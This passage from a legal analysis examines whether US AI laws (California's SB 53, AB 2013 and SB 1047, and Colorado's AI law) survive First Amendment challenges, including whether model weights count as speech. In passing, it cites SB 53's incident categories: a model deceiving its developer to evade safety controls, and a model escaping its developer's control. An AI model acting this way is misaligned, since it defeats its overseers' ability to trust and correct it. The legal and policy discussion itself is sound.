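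The same judges held that California probably could not require reports on climate-related financial risk. Companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their strategies. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes these disclosures as "subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject". The ruling is preliminary and WilmerHale expects further appeals, but for now the court has treated reports of what a company did differently from forecasts of what might go wrong.

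### xAI's challenge to a training data law

A court has already applied some of this law to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and would expose trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that it probably compelled only commercial speech, because it gives the public information "necessary to determine whether they will use" a particular model (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

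xAI had also argued that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data. Bernal replied that the talk of bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that nothing in the law required companies to report on bias. A law that did require this would look much more like the FTC's disclaimer, and Szóka's argument would fit it well.

California's victory was narrow. Bernal thought that the summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to use the Zauderer test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. He used *Central Hudson* instead, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him on 18 November. The court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

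Several groups have defended the law on appeal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, argued that the disclosures are commercial speech and that the Zauderer test should apply. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, wants governments to have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. Its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), says that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens".

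The Knight Institute relies on the public's interest in receiving information, which Barthold uses to protect chatbots' answers from the government. A right to hear a willing speaker does not automatically include a right to make an unwilling one talk, but *Zauderer* partly supports requiring businesses to disclose information. The Court reasoned that commercial speech is protected mainly because it informs customers, so a business has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about what it sells.

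### SB 53, duty by duty

A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". SB 53's heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

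SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. In the framework, a company explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it reduces the danger and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. Most of this describes the company's own procedures, much like the existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could make companies disclose. But SB 53 also requires a company to write a framework if it has none, and to address risks that it may consider imaginary. A challenger would compare this to the climate-risk reports in *Sanchez*. California could answer that the law lets each company choose its own thresholds and doesn't ask anyone to agree that catastrophe is likely.

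SB 53 also covers models that developers use only inside the company, as Mintz (2026) notes in comparing it with the RAISE Act. The link to commerce may be harder to show for these models. Bernal's reasoning about the marketplace fits them poorly, because customers can't choose between models that nobody sells. California has another argument under *Sanchez*, because investors may want to know about dangers in a company's own operations.

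Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Requiring facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses is easy to defend, since they resemble a product label. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which can mix facts with judgments. For example, a developer might report as fact that its model answered 40 of 100 virology questions correctly, then predict that the model would not materially help someone to build a weapon, which competent experts could dispute. A company that summarises an assessment it has already made is still reporting its own opinion, whereas the FTC's draft would require it to adopt the government's opinion.

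Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. They describe events that have already happened, such as an injury caused by a model that escaped its developer's control. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF say that courts may apply their most lenient review to disclosures that are part of a broader regulatory system not mainly concerned with speech. Incident reports fit that description well. Some reports will still involve interpretation. For example, one type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, and engineers may disagree about whether a model has done that.

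Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Like the reports in *NetChoice*, these summaries are confidential but require a company to assess possible harms. But *NetChoice* was about content that might harm children, so companies had to judge which speech was bad. A company can assess the risk that a model will break into computer systems without judging speech, but if the danger is that a model will explain how to make a weapon, the company has to judge the model's words, which makes the summaries more like the *NetChoice* reports.

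New York's RAISE Act will raise some of the same questions. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office could ask companies for test results or tell them how to characterise a disputed risk, and the second kind of rule would be easier to challenge. Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind the federal courts in New York, so courts could uphold a duty there and strike down a similar one in the Ninth Circuit, or the reverse.

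*Sanchez* also creates a problem for legislators who prefer transparency rules because they seem mild. The judges said California could cut emissions by regulating them directly, without regulating companies' speech. If courts applied strict scrutiny to SB 53, a developer could similarly argue that California should regulate dangerous AI development directly. California's legislature tried that in SB 1047, but opponents said that bill restricted speech too.

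## Do rules on training and releasing models, such as SB 1047, restrain speech?

SB 1047 would have regulated how developers build and release their most expensive models. A free-speech challenge would have had to show that training a model or publishing its weights is speech.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of these models that developers had given a large amount of further training at a cost above $10 million.

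Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

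The bill did not require a licence. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and sent the state's attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after releasing a model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, not individual models. But the attorney general could sue, ask a court for an injunction, and in the most serious cases seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation.

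Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave reasons unrelated to free speech. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*.

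### What TechFreedom said about the bill

TechFreedom and seven other groups asked for the veto in an August 2024 letter that NetChoice (2024) published. Their main objection was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, a problem they said the latest amendments had not fixed. They called the harms "entirely theoretical". They also complained that nobody could reliably determine the "average market price" of cloud computing, on which a model's coverage under the bill depended.

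They did not mention the First Amendment or free speech. They raised only users' rights, in a passage quoted from eight members of Congress worried about privacy. Their point about misuse could still help a free-speech challenge, because a court applying strict scrutiny would ask whether California could protect the public just as well by punishing people who misuse models.

TechFreedom's list of related work includes *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, a Reason article by an unidentified author. It predicted that developers would stop releasing open models because the bill would hold them responsible for harmful changes other people made later. The article quotes university researchers who feared for their own work if open releases stopped. This comes close to an argument about scientific freedom, but the article does not make a constitutional argument.

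Szóka does not appear to have commented on SB 1047 in his own name. Other opponents of the bill made the free-speech case against it.

### From encryption code to model weights

Chamber of Progress, which also signed the veto letter, argued that the bill was a prior restraint on code. It cited two Supreme Court decisions, *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), about indecent material online, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), about violent video games. Those decisions protected things that people read, watch or play, but did not settle whether the First Amendment protects the underlying software. AEI's commentary *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* also concluded that the bill probably violated the First Amendment.

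*Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s encryption case, is the better authority for this argument. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to publish it, and the department refused. A trial judge held that the program's source code, the version that people write and read, was speech, much like mathematical or musical notation.

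In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that source code was speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. The panel declined to decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was speech too. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, although many judges have found it persuasive.

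Two other appeals courts reached similar conclusions about source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

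In 2024 a group of civil-society organisations and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, extended the argument to AI, telling the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing model weights might raise a First Amendment problem. They reasoned, roughly, that AI researchers share their research partly by publishing weights, which others can study and build on, much as Bernstein shared his by publishing source code. If the government could not make Bernstein ask permission before publishing, they argued, it should not be able to make AI researchers ask either.

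Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that the comparison to source code fails because people do not communicate with each other in weights. A programmer can read source code and see how the program works, but an expert who opened a file of weights would find billions of numbers and learn almost nothing without running the model or analysing it with other software. Weights mostly control what a computer does, so they are closer to object code.

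He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to teach someone how a padlock works may be to hand over a padlock, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If an object counted as speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it, the First Amendment would cover everything.

Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. Posting weights to protest AI regulation would be expressive, though the government could still win if its reasons for the restriction were unrelated to the protest. A ban on weights could also violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on a video game would violate the rights of players who never look at its object code. On this view, *Brown* is more useful to Chamber of Progress as a case about users than about code. But Rozenshtein argues that most people use AI models through a company's servers and don't need the weights.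 This argument is weaker for the researchers quoted in *Reason*, because their work depends on open models.

### Training as an editorial choice

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, avoids the problem with code by separating a model from the algorithms that run it (*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, 2024). He accepts that algorithms are instructions, which governments have considerable freedom to regulate. But he regards a language model's weights as data that represent a huge collection of human writing. People choose what goes into that collection and how much each part counts, and the Supreme Court had just confirmed in *Moody* that compiling other people's speech is expressive. Paradis concludes that laws on the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny.

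This is the strongest version of the objection to SB 1047, and it resembles the editorial-control argument that Szóka and his co-authors later applied to chatbots' answers. Its supporters can reply to Rozenshtein that nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either, yet the First Amendment protects the music. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. Chinese developers already remove forbidden material from their training data to satisfy the authorities. If an American state ordered developers to do the same, it would be censoring them even if the order never mentioned outputs.

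The comparison with a compact disc is limited, because a disc reproduces a particular recording. Paradis concedes that a language model is much further removed from its sources and generally doesn't convey a discrete idea. The Fox News example also favours his side, because few developers would spend $100 million on a model trained only on one channel's transcripts. The models SB 1047 covered were mostly going to be general-purpose, and their developers want them to handle almost any topic.

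Paradis also compares limits on a model's size to limits on image resolution, and thinks both should face strict scrutiny. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume of concerts in Central Park under a more lenient test, because the city did not object to what the musicians played. SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations looks more like a volume limit than a restriction on particular messages.

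In a later paper, *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which parts of an AI system are speech. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, but not model weights. They note that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

### What a safety rule is aimed at

Salib and two colleagues, including Rozenshtein, responded to SB 1047's critics in June 2024, when the bill still required developers to certify their models as safe. They addressed "critics" in general and did not name Szóka or TechFreedom. They share Rozenshtein's view that weights express almost nothing, but they also defend the bill on the assumption that this view is wrong.

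Salib and colleagues argue that California wanted to restrict dangerous models because of what the models could do, regardless of what they might express. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules, which here also requires that the government's purpose be unrelated to suppressing expression. The Supreme Court has accepted interests as modest as keeping broadcast television available, so preventing mass deaths would easily qualify. They compare a hazard test to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which may stop protesters from burning an effigy but isn't aimed at protest.

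They would not defend every rule. A law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional, and a state that rejected every safety certificate without reading it would probably lose in court too.

The fire comparison is imperfect. Officials can enforce a ban on fires without knowing what a protest is about, because a fire is equally dangerous whatever the protesters believe. But someone has to read a language model's answers to find out whether it will help design a weapon. A court could decide that this makes the test content-based and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher, who want government to restrict dangerous models, see a real chance of this and advise legislators to plan for it.

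### Would a release test be a prior restraint?

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. The classic kind is an order forbidding publication, which courts almost never allow. The government failed to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, the government won an order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but only one trial court ruled on the case, and the government dropped it after a newspaper published similar information.

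The other kind is a licensing scheme. Courts are suspicious of these schemes but will uphold one if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, and applicants can go to court, where the government must justify a refusal. A scheme that does not depend on the content of speech may not need all of these safeguards. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could meet the requirements.

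SB 1047 doesn't fit either description well. The bill did not require developers to get anyone's approval, and a law that threatens to punish people after they publish is not normally a prior restraint, even if the threat stops them from publishing. Chamber of Progress would have had a better argument if the attorney general had obtained an injunction before a release, since such an order is a standard example of a prior restraint.

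### A model that fails a hazard test

A state might bar a developer from publishing a model's weights until outside experts have tried and failed to get the model to design a new biological weapon. Salib and colleagues discuss a similar test and think it would be lawful even if the developer couldn't find a reliable way to stop the model from helping and had to shelve it.

If Rozenshtein is right about weights, the developer has little basis for a free-speech claim. Users might have such a claim, but the state could reply that they can still use the model's harmless abilities through a website where the developer blocks dangerous requests.

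If Paradis is right, the state has to satisfy strict scrutiny. It clearly has a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help it show that the danger does not have to be imminent. There the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even though the challengers wanted to teach the groups peaceful ways to resolve disputes, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was close.

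Narrow tailoring would be harder to show. The developer could argue, as the governor did in his veto letter, that the state should punish whoever misuses the model. Paradis suggests another alternative, prohibiting AI systems from producing dangerous instructions. Neither works very well once the weights are public. People who download them can remove the safeguards, the developer can't take the copies back, and a prosecution after an attack comes too late to prevent it. This is a good reason to act before release. That reason would be much less persuasive if the weapon design were already in libraries, the situation SB 1047's exception for available information was meant to cover.

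The state could still lose because of its procedures. If the law required an agency to approve the release, the developer could challenge the licensing scheme without disputing that its model was dangerous. It could do so if the law did not define a failed test, or if the law let the agency wait a year before deciding.

If the experts were instead checking whether the model gave approved answers about immigration, the developer would have a very strong case, and the objections that Szóka and his co-authors raised against the FTC would apply directly. Those objections are harder to apply to the weapons test. A developer whose model fails it usually doesn't want to tell anyone how to make a weapon, so the state isn't overruling an editorial judgment about what to say. The developer could complain that the rule stops it from publishing everything else in the model, but that complaint concerns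 the rule's breadth, and courts often apply a more lenient standard to such complaints. Szóka has not said which position he would take.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over the state's original AI law, which required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". According to the R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, xAI argued that the law pressured developers to change their training, prompts, outputs and disclosures to suit the state's moral views. R Street had signed the 2024 veto letter, which did not mention the First Amendment. Its 2026 commentary makes free speech the main objection and calls AI systems, in an important sense, "made of speech".

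xAI could win on this theory without proving that weights are speech. If a state pushes developers to train their models towards its preferred answers on disputed questions, it is controlling what the models tell people, and training is only the means. Szóka and his co-authors made a similar complaint about the FTC, which wanted to discourage the very adjustments that it thought Colorado's law encouraged. The two governments were pushing developers in opposite directions, and a court that objected to one kind of pressure would find it hard to approve the other.

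Colorado had a reasonable answer for at least some uses of AI. When an employer uses a system to reject job applicants, the rejection is a decision about a person, and a law against hiring discrimination doesn't become censorship because the software works with words. The answer is less convincing for a chatbot that discusses the causes of inequality. R Street also writes as an opponent of the law, and its commentary gives no example of a developer that changed its training in response.

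Musk's cautious support for SB 1047 is consistent with his company's suit, since a duty to prevent mass casualties doesn't require a developer to take sides in a political argument. The suit may never lead to a ruling on training, because Colorado replaced the law the following month with the narrower one that the FTC now criticises.

Szóka does not appear to have commented publicly on 2026 proposals for the federal government to review AI models before release. If officials could refuse permission, such a review would be a licensing scheme in a way that SB 1047 was not, so the prior restraint argument against it would be stronger.
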